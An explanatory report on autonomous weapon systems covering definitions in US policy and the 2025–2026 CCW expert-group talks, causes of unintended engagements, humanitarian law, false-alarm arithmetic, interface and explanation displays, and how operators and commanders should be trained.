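# Autonomous weapon systems: operator information, training, risk assessment and fail-safe measures

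## Autonomous weapons, their operators and the ways they fail

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and engages (attacks) targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. The operator is the person who activates the weapon, supervises it or can stop it, and the commander is the person who orders or authorises its use. The operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explained in November 2026.

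With an autonomous weapon, decisions that a soldier would normally make while looking at a target have to be made earlier. The commander and operator choose the weapon, the area, the duration and the kind of target, then rely on the machine to behave as they expect. They need to know enough about it to have good reason for that expectation, and they need some way to limit the harm if they are wrong.

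An autonomous weapon's sensors pick up a heat source, an outline or a radar emission, and its software compares the reading with a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as a target. Some weapons do this with artificial intelligence and others with simple fixed rules. The definition covers both, though AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

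### Where the definitions draw the line

Two definitions matter most in practice. The first, from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. As Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by AWS*, this means that anything the definition reserves for an operator is reserved for a human.

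The other definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, describes an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of the target, as when a soldier instructs it to attack any tank of a given model inside a given square. Despite the word "lethal" in the group's name, the draft also covers weapons that only injure people or damage objects.

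The final characterisation, which the group adopted in September 2026, depends on what a system can do. Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read his understanding of the paragraph into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that neither a system's intended purpose nor its primary function determines whether it is covered, and that the group had considered such wording but not adopted it. The US Department of Defense, by contrast, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that could choose its own targets, but that its owner means to use only against targets picked by a person, may therefore count as semi-autonomous under American policy and still fall within the Geneva group's characterisation.

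The Pentagon treats a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group that an operator can select. It treats a model of tank as a class, and considers a weapon that searches for members of a class autonomous. In den Bosch recorded nearly the same distinction. "Fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves after launch, are harder to classify. American policy treats them as semi-autonomous provided that the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on.

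Several states disliked an exclusion of this kind. Ireland's delegate, speaking at the September session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), called it a loophole, because the operator's assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer and farther the weapon travels. In a hypothetical case, an operator sees a convoy that can move at 40 kilometres an hour. Fifteen minutes later it may be anywhere within 10 kilometres, a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After an hour the circle covers about 5,000 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would shrink both areas, but other vehicles may also have driven into them by then. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack, which would deal with much of the problem.

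### What a person can still do after launch

Weapons differ in how much control people have over them once they are in use, and this determines what an operator can do about a mistake.

Some weapons need a person's approval for each attack. For example, a crew on the ground decides on every weapon release from the MQ-9 Reaper, an American remotely piloted aircraft. Software may find, track and rank possible targets for such a crew without making the weapon autonomous, as long as the crew chooses the target. That choice is less meaningful if the crew falls into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

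Supervised weapons select and engage targets by themselves while an operator watches and can intervene. Patriot, the American air and missile defence system, can work this way in its automatic mode. The US definition of a supervised weapon requires that the operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A stop button alone does not meet this requirement. If the weapon fires four seconds after detecting an object and the operator needs eight seconds to recognise an error, the button may prevent a second shot, but the operator can stop the first missile from hitting only by destroying or diverting it in flight.

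There are other weapons that operators cannot control after launch, apart from any limits the designers and crew have already set on the flight. A common example is Israel's original Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives on it.

These categories describe a weapon in a given mode at a given moment. One system may offer several modes, and a supervised weapon becomes one that nobody can reach while its radio link is down.

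### Unintended engagements and their causes

An unintended engagement is an attack on a person or object that the commander and operator did not mean to attack. The US Department of Defense also includes attacks that hit the right target but cause more collateral damage than the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The term does not cover deliberate attacks on civilians, which are crimes that better engineering would do little to prevent.

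Failure is a wider notion: any loss of intended function, or any inability of the system to perform as its designers or users intended. Many failures harm nobody, as when a missile falls into the sea. The department lists causes that can lead to an unintended engagement, and they work in rather different ways:

- **Human error.** An operator enters the wrong coordinates, or leaves a system in automatic mode when friendly aircraft are due. The department lists faulty interaction between person and machine separately, for instance when a display does not make clear which of the two is about to act.
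- **Malfunction.** A sensor drifts out of alignment or a control surface sticks, and the weapon strikes somewhere other than where it aimed.
- **Lost communications.** An order to abort never arrives, or the weapon goes on using an old map of where friendly troops are.
- **Software faults.** A coding error may lie dormant through years of routine use and appear only under a rare combination of inputs.
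- **Enemy interference.** Opponents jam radio links, send false signals (spoofing), set out decoys, break into networks or tamper with parts in the supply chain.
- **Conditions outside those tested.** A weapon's operating conditions are the terrain, weather, clutter and countermeasures for which its developers have shown how well it performs. Beyond them, a good test record is weak evidence.

Causes of failure often occur together. An enemy who jams the link to a supervised weapon prevents the operator from stopping it just when false signals may be misdirecting it. The department's definition of failure also includes a "perceived" loss of function. An operator who wrongly believes that a weapon has malfunctioned may shut it down while people depend on it.

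An attack can also go wrong when every component works. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to purely civilian use. A weapon launched while the bus carried soldiers could strike after it had returned to civilian use, killing civilians even though the bus matched the target profile perfectly. For this reason the ICRC wants to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, whose status is much less likely to change between launch and strike.

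### Three rules of humanitarian law

International humanitarian law governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight. It binds states, parties to the conflict and individuals, not machines, so the people who use an autonomous weapon must themselves comply with the rules. Three of these rules matter most for the use of autonomous weapons.

The principle of **distinction** allows attacks on combatants and military objectives and forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. It also protects fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. An autonomous weapon's target profile has to capture these differences, and some are much easier to specify than others. A tank has a characteristic shape and heat, whereas surrender depends on what a person is doing and means to do. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people would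 not carry a significant risk of violating the law.

**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law gives no formula for comparing the two, so a person has to weigh them using the information available. A commander using an autonomous weapon must do this for every place the weapon might strike. If the weapon may search an area of ten kilometres by ten with a village in one corner, the commander's assessment must cover the village as well as the open fields.

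**Precautions in attack** require those who plan and decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If nobody can reach the weapon during the attack, the people responsible can meet this last duty only in advance, through mission parameters, which are limits set for one use, such as target types, area, duration and number of attacks. The GGE's draft of December 2025 accordingly prohibited the use of a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in the attack as the law requires.

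### Why the safe state is not obvious

A fail-safe is a design feature or procedure that brings a system to a less harmful state when something fails. If a lift's cable breaks, brakes grip the rails, because a stationary lift is safer than a falling one. The choice is less simple for weapons, because holding fire is not always the safe state.

A fault could leave a missile defence battery beside an air base unable to tell incoming missiles from friendly aircraft. If an unidentified object then approaches, holding fire avoids shooting down a friendly aircraft but leaves everybody on the base exposed. In an invented example, a missile would kill 50 people on the base, the aircraft would have a crew of two, and the battery never misses. If p is the probability that the object is a missile, holding fire leads to 50p expected deaths and firing leads to 2(1 − p), so firing leads to fewer whenever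 p is above about 4 per cent. If the base were instead under a civil air route, where the object might be an airliner with 150 people aboard, the threshold would rise to 75 per cent. The same fault can therefore require opposite defaults, depending on what else is in the sky.

This calculation shows that a designer cannot choose the safe state by looking at the weapon alone. The US Department of Defense acknowledges this when it explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, not reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The calculation does not settle whether to fire, because the crew still have to do what is feasible to verify the target, whatever the result.

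As a middle course, the battery can revert to requiring a person's approval before each shot, if there is time. A missile detected 20 kilometres away arrives in about 67 seconds at 300 metres a second, and in about 22 seconds at 900 metres a second. The crew has less time than this to decide, because their interceptor needs time to reach the missile.

### Where the UN talks stand

States began discussing these weapons under the CCW in 2013, when they agreed on a mandate for informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group followed, and by 2019 it had adopted eleven guiding principles. One of these, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, is that humans cannot delegate responsibility for compliance with the law to machines. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "elements of an instrument"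 by consensus, without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding.

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, although by actual clock time it was early on the 5th. In den Bosch presented the report at the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* and listed five elements: a characterisation of the weapons; an affirmation that humanitarian law applies; a requirement of human judgement and control (the talks' phrase for what people must decide and be able to influence); measures to reduce risk across a weapon's life; and provisions on accountability.

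Reaching consensus meant cutting the text. On 3 September, in another sitting of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that he had dropped one paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria regretted the loss of its provisions on manufacture. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports larger cuts, with the final text no longer referring to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria also complained that important paragraphs were deleted at the last minute at the wish of a few delegations.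 The loss of predictability and reliability matters a good deal for operators, and the ICRC had called those requirements essential a month earlier. According to the chair, the text still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances.

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the following morning. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, so whether the instrument will be legally binding is still undecided.

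More than 95 states at the conference support the treaty and want binding rules, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had urged a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some systems and regulate others. Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and would let each state decide what forms human control should take. The United States also considers existing law sufficient. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), the United States and Israel opposed the call for binding rules. The ICRC wants a binding instrument that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest.

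The CCW works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a single objection can block a mandate, however many states support it. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Assembly decides by vote, and Stop Killer Robots has named it as a possible forum for negotiating a treaty if the CCW cannot agree. A treaty made there would bind only the states that joined it, which might not include the largest producers of these weapons.

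## What operators need to know

Commanders and operators need to know what an autonomous weapon can and cannot do, the facts of the current mission, and what the weapon is doing now. They learn these things at different times and from different people. Even if they know the weapon well, they can misjudge it because they lack one fact about the mission.

### The weapon, the mission and the live picture

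Developers and testers supply the facts about the weapon. The target profile matters most, because the weapon will attack whatever matches it. For example, a profile that describes a tracked vehicle more than six metres long with a hot engine at the rear matches a tank, but it may also match a large excavator that has just stopped work. An operator who knows only that the weapon "attacks tanks" will not think to check for excavators nearby. Operators also need to know the operating conditions, the failures that testers have seen and the error rates they measured. A software update can change all of these, so operators should know whether their version was tested.

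Facts about the mission come from reconnaissance, other units and local knowledge. They include where civilians and friendly forces are, whether the enemy is jamming signals, and how old each report is. How much a fact matters often depends on the weapon, so somebody has to consider the weapon and the mission together. For example, jamming of satellite navigation is a much more serious problem for a munition that steers by satellite than for one that compares the ground with a stored map.

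Operators need live information on the weapon's mode, its location, its selected target, the confidence level for that selection and the state of the radio link. This information goes out of date quickly. If a munition flies at 100 kilometres an hour and last reported three minutes ago, it may be five kilometres from the position on the screen. Showing that position without the time of the report could do more harm than showing nothing.

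Before authorising an attack, the commander mainly needs the facts about the weapon and the mission to decide whether to use the weapon and within what limits. The operator relies more on the live picture, but needs enough of the other information to interpret it. An operator who sees the weapon choose a vehicle beside a quarry will recognise the warning only if they know about the excavators. According to the United Nations transcript of the September talks, the British delegate wanted guidance, training and instructions to reach everyone in the responsible chain of command and control, "in particular" those operating the weapons.

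*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes three ways to control these weapons: limiting the weapon's parameters, limiting the environment in which it is used, and having people interact with it during use. Each requires different information. For example, nobody can set a sensible boundary for the search area without knowing who lives there. If nobody can communicate with the weapon after launch, the first two kinds of control have to suffice.

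The US Department of Defense directive requires a weapon to end an engagement or get further input from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. An operator asked for input needs to know what has changed since launch, because a prompt that offers only "continue" or "abort" gives little basis for choosing.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

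Error rates are the easiest of these facts to misread. In a hypothetical case, a recogniser detects 95 per cent of tanks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other vehicles as tanks. The commander plans to use it in an area with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them tanks.

Among 20 tanks and 980 other vehicles, the recogniser flags 19 of the tanks and about 20 of the others (2 per cent of 980 is 19.6). About half of its alarms are false, although each error rate looks small, because the other vehicles outnumber the tanks by 49 to 1.

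The developer could truthfully describe this recogniser as 98 per cent accurate, since it classifies about 979 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. But a device that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly and would be useless. Overall accuracy mostly reflects how rarely the recogniser flags ordinary vehicles, because most of the vehicles are ordinary.

In general, if *d* is the share of tanks detected, *f* the share of other vehicles wrongly flagged and *p* the share of vehicles that are tanks, the share of alarms that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The same recogniser gives very different results as *p* changes:

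| Tanks among the 1,000 vehicles | Tanks flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 1 in 5 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| 1 in 50 | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 1 in 500 | 2 | 20 | 9% |

A commander who saw the weapon perform well against an armoured column could be badly surprised by its performance a week later on a road full of refugees and farm traffic, even if the recogniser works as well as before.

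Dust could also make the recogniser less reliable. If it raised the false-alarm rate from 2 to 6 per cent, the recogniser would flag about 59 other vehicles in the original area, and only a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Thirty decoys would add 27 false alarms if the recogniser misidentified nine in ten of them as targets.

Designers can reduce false alarms by setting the recogniser to require stronger evidence before it flags a vehicle. Suppose a stricter setting detects 80 per cent of tanks and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of other vehicles. It then flags 16 tanks and about 2 other vehicles, so roughly eight in nine alarms are correct, but it misses four tanks where the looser setting missed one. The right balance depends on the consequences of missing a tank and on who is in the other vehicles, and the developer cannot know either in advance.

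Checking each vehicle twice may prevent fewer errors than operators expect, because an excavator that resembles a tank on the first look will probably resemble one on the second. The recogniser would wrongly flag the same vehicle both times in only 0.04 per cent of cases if the two errors were independent, so the real rate is probably higher.

An accuracy figure is useful only if it comes with both error rates, the setting that produced them, the test conditions, the number of trials and a list of the objects that the recogniser confuses with targets. The number of trials matters because a small test leaves the error rates uncertain. Two false alarms in a test on 100 ordinary vehicles give a measured rate of 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. The commander must also estimate how many targets and how many other vehicles are in the area, because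 no test of the weapon can supply those numbers.

The commander needs to know the expected number of false alarms as well as their share of all alarms. Twenty wrongly flagged vehicles are a nuisance if the crew has time to examine each one before firing and does so properly. If the weapon attacks whatever it flags, they can result in up to twenty unintended engagements.

### How interfaces carry the information

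An interface is the part of a system that gives its user information and controls. For a remotely operated weapon, it may be the operator's only contact with the machine and its surroundings.

The US Department of Defense sets three requirements for interfaces, so that operators can make informed decisions about engaging targets. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by clearly indicating which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

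The rule about who performs which action addresses a common source of confusion. If an air defence display shows the word AUTO, a new operator might think that the system tracks aircraft automatically but waits for an order to fire, when in fact it will fire by itself. A line reading "will fire at track 14 in 9 seconds unless you press HOLD" makes this clear and shows the operator how much time is left.

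The directive's passage on interfaces gives no measure of "readily understandable". For example, it does not specify how quickly an operator should notice a change of mode, or what percentage of trained operators should interpret a warning correctly. So programme managers have to turn the rule into requirements they can test.

The Geneva group has been more general. One of its 2019 guiding principles, which Puscas quotes, is that interaction between people and machines should ensure that the potential use of these weapons complies with international law. Under the principle, the quality and extent of that interaction depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. The principle does not specify what an interface must show. In the drafts of September 2026, the paragraph on understanding the weapons covered testing, guidance and training, and the weapons'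 properties.

Puscas calls an interface usable if engineers have built it so that its users can achieve their goals. She argues that an interface is an effective means of control only if it is highly usable and its operators have adequate training. Both become harder to achieve as weapons take over more functions, because the interface has to show more and operators have to learn more. Operators may trust the machine too much or too little, and she thinks AI makes both problems worse. If the system keeps learning while in use, operators also have to update their understanding of how it behaves.

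These findings are plausible, but they rest mainly on expert judgement and experience with other machines. Puscas interviewed eight experts and took several examples from automation in the vehicle industry. She notes that most of the available research concerns automated systems that behave fairly predictably. This is good evidence of the mistakes designers should expect, but weaker evidence of how often the crew of a particular weapon will make them.

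An interface can also show too much. A supervisor with twelve munitions in the air could have sixty items of status to follow if each munition reports its mode, location, target, confidence and link. One sensible design would keep most of these in the background and highlight departures from the plan, such as a munition nearing its boundary or a lost link. That works only for departures the designers anticipated. Puscas values live interfaces partly because circumstances on the ground can overturn the assumptions behind a plan, and designers will not have programmed the display to flag every such change.

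### What explanation displays can show

Older weapons that follow fixed rules are fairly easy to explain because an engineer can point to the rule, such as "attack any radar that transmits in a certain band". A learned model has no such rule. Its developers show it many labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs mostly match the labels. Engineers can inspect these numbers but cannot tell from them, in ordinary terms, why the model classified a particular vehicle as a tank.

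Explanation displays are meant to fill this gap. Puscas describes dashboards that show part of the AI's process or its conclusions. She considers such efforts important but warns that they add complexities that can compromise human control.

The simplest display is a confidence score. A score of 97 per cent means that the vehicle is a tank in 97 cases out of 100 only if the developers have checked the scores against real outcomes, and only for a similar mix of vehicles. An operator will naturally read the score this way whether or not those conditions hold. If theścores were checked on a test set in which half of the vehicles were tanks, the same score in an area where 1 vehicle in 50 is a tank would correspond to a probability of about 40 per cent, with everything else unchanged. Like the accuracy figure, the score depends on the mix of vehicles, and its precision makes this harder to notice.

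A heat map marks the parts of the image that influenced the model most, which can reveal that the model relied on the wrong features. If the map highlights churned mud around the vehicle but not the vehicle itself, the model may have learned that tanks tend to appear in mud, and the operator has grounds to distrust it. A map that highlights the turret is more reassuring, but a decoy also has a turret. The map also does not show how the model interpreted the turret, or how it would treat a type of vehicle that was missing from its training.

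Other displays show the training images that most resemble the object in view. An operator may notice that none of them looks much like it, a useful sign that the object is unlike those the weapon was trained on. None of these displays can supply information that the sensors never collected. If the crew of a tank is trying to surrender and the model has learned only to recognise vehicles, an explanation of why it recognised a tank will be correct but will not help the operator recognise the surrender.

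A display that an operator finds convincing may not improve the operator's decisions. Suppose an operator must approve or reject each of the 19 correct and 20 false alarms from the earlier case, with invented figures for the approvals. Without an explanation, the operator approves all 19 tanks and 10 false alarms. With display A, the operator approves 18 tanks and 4 false alarms. With display B, which offers a plausible reason for every alarm, the operator approves 19 tanks and 16 false alarms. The operator makes 34 correct decisions out of 39 with A, 29 without an explanation and only 23 with B, even though B leads to one more tank being approved than A. Display B would in effect encourage automation bias. An experiment on these displays therefore has to count errors on the machine's bad recommendations separately from errors on its good ones.

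An operator may have only seconds to veto a shot, which further limits the value of explanations. If nobody can communicate with a weapon after launch, a live explanation cannot affect the attack, and explanations are more useful to those who test the weapon beforehand or investigate it afterwards. The US Department of Defense requires technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", which can include people other than the operator.

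### The dispute over four properties

In Geneva, the question of what people must be able to understand about a weapon became a dispute over whether to require it to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On 3 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript (which software produces and which is not an official record), a delegate from Nottingham University proposed definitions:

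- **Predictability** is being able to anticipate the weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use.
- **Reliability** is the probability that the weapon functions correctly and has its anticipated effects.
- **Traceability** is recording, keeping and reconstructing its inputs, outputs and behaviour.
- **Explainability** is being able to understand those inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions.

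A weapon can have some of these properties without the others. A recogniser that mistakes every excavator for a tank is predictable in that respect, and a commander can plan around the fault, but it is not reliable where there are excavators. A recogniser that errs once in a thousand times, with no visible pattern, is reliable, but nobody can foresee which cases it will get wrong. A complete log can show what the camera recorded and which vehicle the weapon chose without showing why it chose that vehicle.

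All four requirements appeared in the draft report that the UN's disarmament office lists as circulated on 7 July (UNODA, 2026). The draft also included a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC defended the requirements, arguing that together with this ban they put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. It also considered adequate predictability and reliability necessary for meaningful human control.

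When the group discussed the provision on 2 September, much of the disagreement was about degree. Australia, Singapore and Japan supported a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", according to the United Nations transcript. The United Kingdom's delegate was concerned about the word "traceable", which she said technically refers to reconstructing a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. She suggested that referring simply to explainability would be clearer.

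The chair's revision the next morning did the opposite, keeping "traceable" and dropping "explainable". According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch acknowledged when introducing it that some delegations thought the terms were not agreed under humanitarian law and had no shared interpretation. He said he had kept the paragraph because it mattered greatly to many other delegations, and had tried to clarify what the terms required.

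According to the United Nations transcript, the United States said that afternoon that it would prefer to delete the provision, mainly because of its terminology, but was willing to work on the concepts. It also wanted this paragraph and the two after it, which dealt with bias, to make clear that the purpose of the measures was compliance with humanitarian law. Israel supported deletion, saying it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to the law, and objected to "traceable" in particular. Türkiye asked for a qualifier rather than deletion, arguing that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, or for any complex system.

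Pakistan replied that nobody was seeking absolute predictability and that it would consider any qualifier. But its delegate said that people cannot anticipate a weapon's effects unless it behaves predictably, and he did not see how states could ensure accountability without traceability. Switzerland asked how a state could assess collateral damage if it could not predict the effects of the system it wanted to use. Ireland, Panama, Austria, Belgium and Peru also wanted to keep the provision, though several were open to rewording it.

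According to Human Rights Watch, the final text kept none of the four. The chair's summary of it a week later, in another United Nations transcript, does not mention them either. Because they had been in dispute until the last days, the chair would probably have mentioned them if they had been kept.

The objection that the terms are unclear is partly justified, especially for "traceable". The American principle of traceability is mostly about whether personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and its development, with transparent and auditable methods. Nottingham's definition is about records of inputs and behaviour, and the British description includes the logic behind an output. A state could therefore meet one of these standards and fail another. However, a definition can usually fix an unclear term, and the group already had one available.

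The properties do seem connected with the law. None of them is a separate legal requirement, but proportionality and precautions both presuppose that an attacker can foresee the effects of an attack. The point about absolute predictability supports adding a qualifier, which the defenders were ready to accept. American policy already requires weapon technologies to be explainable by relevant personnel and lists "traceable" and "reliable" among its principles for military AI. This suggests that the United States objected less to the properties than to what an international text might commit it to.

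How much operators have lost depends on what the rest of the draft preserves. On 2 September, according to the UN transcript, a delegate from Utrecht University argued that much of the substance already appeared elsewhere in the draft. The delegate said predictability was implicit in the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate, reliability in the provisions on testing and bias, and explainability in the requirement that people can understand the weapon. Traceability had the least support elsewhere, so the delegate proposed adding that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. The natural place for this was the paragraph on internal mechanisms for investigation and reporting, but the next day's draft had cut the references to investigating and reporting from that paragraph, as the British delegate pointed out.

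The requirement to understand the weapon was also weakened. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair's revision of 3 September changed the aim from ensuring an understanding to ensuring that the weapon "can be understood", because understanding itself is difficult to ensure. This is realistic, but a weapon that can be understood may still be operated by a crew that has not learned how it works.

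States that buy these weapons abroad may also have difficulty getting the information they need. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye stated for the record before the report's adoption that the report should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. An operator can manage without source code, but somebody on the buyer's side needs to know which vehicles the recogniser confuses with tanks and which conditions its training did not cover. If the weapon strikes an excavator, investigators will need the log to tell a recognition error from spoofing or from a search area that the crew entered wrongly. Buyers would be wise to require access to this information in the contract.

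## Training operators and commanders

Training has to provide instruction in the rules and the manual, skill in performing the procedures, and calibrated trust, which means relying on the system as much as its reliability in the current conditions warrants. A crew that knows the whole manual can still attack the wrong vehicle if it has never practised stopping the weapon or has fallen into automation bias.

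### Instruction, skill and calibrated trust

Instruction covers the law, the rules of engagement, and the weapon's modes, target profile and operating conditions. A written examination can test this if the questions ask trainees to apply what they know. A question about the maximum search time tests only memory. An examiner could instead give trainees a map that includes a quarry and ask where they would draw the boundary of the search area, to test whether they understand that the weapon misidentifies excavators as tanks.

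Skill is the ability to enter a search area, read and change the mode, order an abort and report a fault. An examiner can measure it by timing trainees and counting their errors, preferably while they are busy with another task, because someone who can stop an attack in three seconds when expecting a fault may need ten while answering the radio.

Calibrated trust is harder to teach because the right amount of reliance changes with the conditions. Examiners can test it by asking trainees, before each simulator run, how many of the weapon's next 20 alarms will be false. Suppose the correct answer is 2 in clear weather and 10 in dust. A trainee who predicts 2 both times has not learned how dust affects the sensors. A trainee who predicts both numbers correctly but then approves all 40 alarms knows that dust causes more false alarms but does not act on it. The examiner should score responses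 to the 12 false alarms separately, as in an experiment on explanation displays. Rejecting all 40 alarms is also a failure because it would leave 28 real targets alone, and in missile defence people could die as a result.

### What the official texts ask for

The US Department of Defense requires its military departments to certify that operators have trained in a system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures, so that they can exercise appropriate judgement and follow the law. The military departments must also review the training periodically. The training is meant to teach operators and commanders what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. The Department of Defense's training policy covers whole units and staffs as well as individuals.

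Before a new autonomous weapon enters service, senior officials verify that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it. Certain supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships are exempt from this review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. The departments must still certify operators in both cases, but a waiver removes the outside check when urgency makes people most likely to shorten training.

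The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS provides that states should ensure appropriate guidance, training and instructions for operators and the responsible chain of command. Under a later paragraph, states should give personnel guidance and instructions consistent with humanitarian law, and train them to understand this guidance and the limitations of the weapon's autonomous functions in the circumstances in which they expect to use it. The draft does not mention practice at stopping a weapon.

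Neither text sets a number of training hours, a pass mark or an interval between refresher courses. This is reasonable, because operators of a munition that attacks radars at sea need a different course from operators of one that searches for vehicles near villages. However, a directive could require each weapon programme to set its own figures and justify them. The American text is clearer about who certifies, but it assigns this to the departments that train the operators and need them in the field, so an examiner whose unit is short of crews has a reason to pass a doubtful trainee.

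### Australia's system of control

Australia presented a more structured approach, which it calls a "system of control", to the Geneva group in 2019. Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, describes its nine stages, which begin with the government's strategic priorities and end with an evaluation after each action that feeds back into the earlier stages. She compares the system with the controls on a rifle. Before a soldier fires, a government has decided to buy the weapon, testers have checked it, lawyers have reviewed it and somebody has taught the soldier how to use it and what its limits are. On this view, people do not always need direct control at the moment of the strike, because they have exercised control at many earlier points. Training is one of those points, so the approach relies heavily on it.

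*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) includes training and certification twice in its summary. Personnel receive proficiency and legal training when the armed forces accept the weapon, alongside its tests and legal review, and they train and certify again before deployment. The repetition is sensible because the second round can deal with the particular theatre. A crew that qualified in an empty desert may deploy six months later to a valley full of farm machinery, with different rules of engagement and an enemy who jams satellite navigation.

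Sanders, who spent several decades in the Australian Army, thinks the system is useful but unfinished. She warns that a force could adopt it superficially and change nothing, because it largely describes how a modern military already buys and uses weapons. With so many stages, each official may also assume that another has dealt with a problem, leaving no one responsible. She thinks one important test of the system is whether it can ensure that an operator understands the weapon's limitations in a novel situation.

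The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) partly addresses the worry about responsibility by making an identifiable "Accountable Officer" answerable for a system at every stage of its life. This officer's duties include ensuring that users are trained and supported "commensurate with the risk". When the role passes to someone else, the outgoing officer must first communicate the system's risks, limitations and controls. But the policy does not specify how much training a given risk requires. It covers every military use of AI, from logistics to weapons, and could hardly set one training standard for all of them. The standards that Sanders found missing would have to come from documents for individual weapons.

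### A training programme, step by step

A sound programme would begin with the weapon's limits. Puscas cites an expert who observed that engineers tend to emphasise where a system works best and struggle to be open about its weaknesses. This is a reason to have testers teach part of the course. Trainees could go through recorded errors and work out the cause of each. They should also learn who does what in each mode.

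Trainees then move to simulator sessions in which instructors insert faults without warning, such as a misidentified vehicle, a frozen position or a display that has missed a change of mode. If every second alarm is false, trainees learn to suspect everything, and the instructor learns little about how they will behave after hours of correct alarms. Realistic rates require longer sessions. If one alarm in 20 is false and each alarm takes two minutes, a trainee needs nearly seven hours to meet ten false alarms. It seems best to use frequent faults early, to teach trainees what they look like, and long sessions at a realistic rate later.

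Instructors can degrade the sensors and the radio link, sometimes gradually and sometimes all at once, and ask trainees to say when they would stop relying on the weapon. Handovers deserve particular attention. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) examined 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships and found that unsafe operator actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. A comparable scenario for a weapon would leave the trainee with nothing to do for 40 minutes before the system prompts them for a decision.

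Trainees also need to practise refusing. Stopping an attack in time depends partly on speed, which repetition can improve. Declining to launch, or telling a superior that the weapon is unsuitable that day, is a social skill, so the commander should take part in the exercise and occasionally give an order that the operator ought to question. If an operator is reprimanded for slowing things down by objecting, the rest of the unit will learn not to object. In some scenarios, stopping needlessly should have a bad outcome, such as a simulated missile hitting its target because the operator stopped the weapon from intercepting it.

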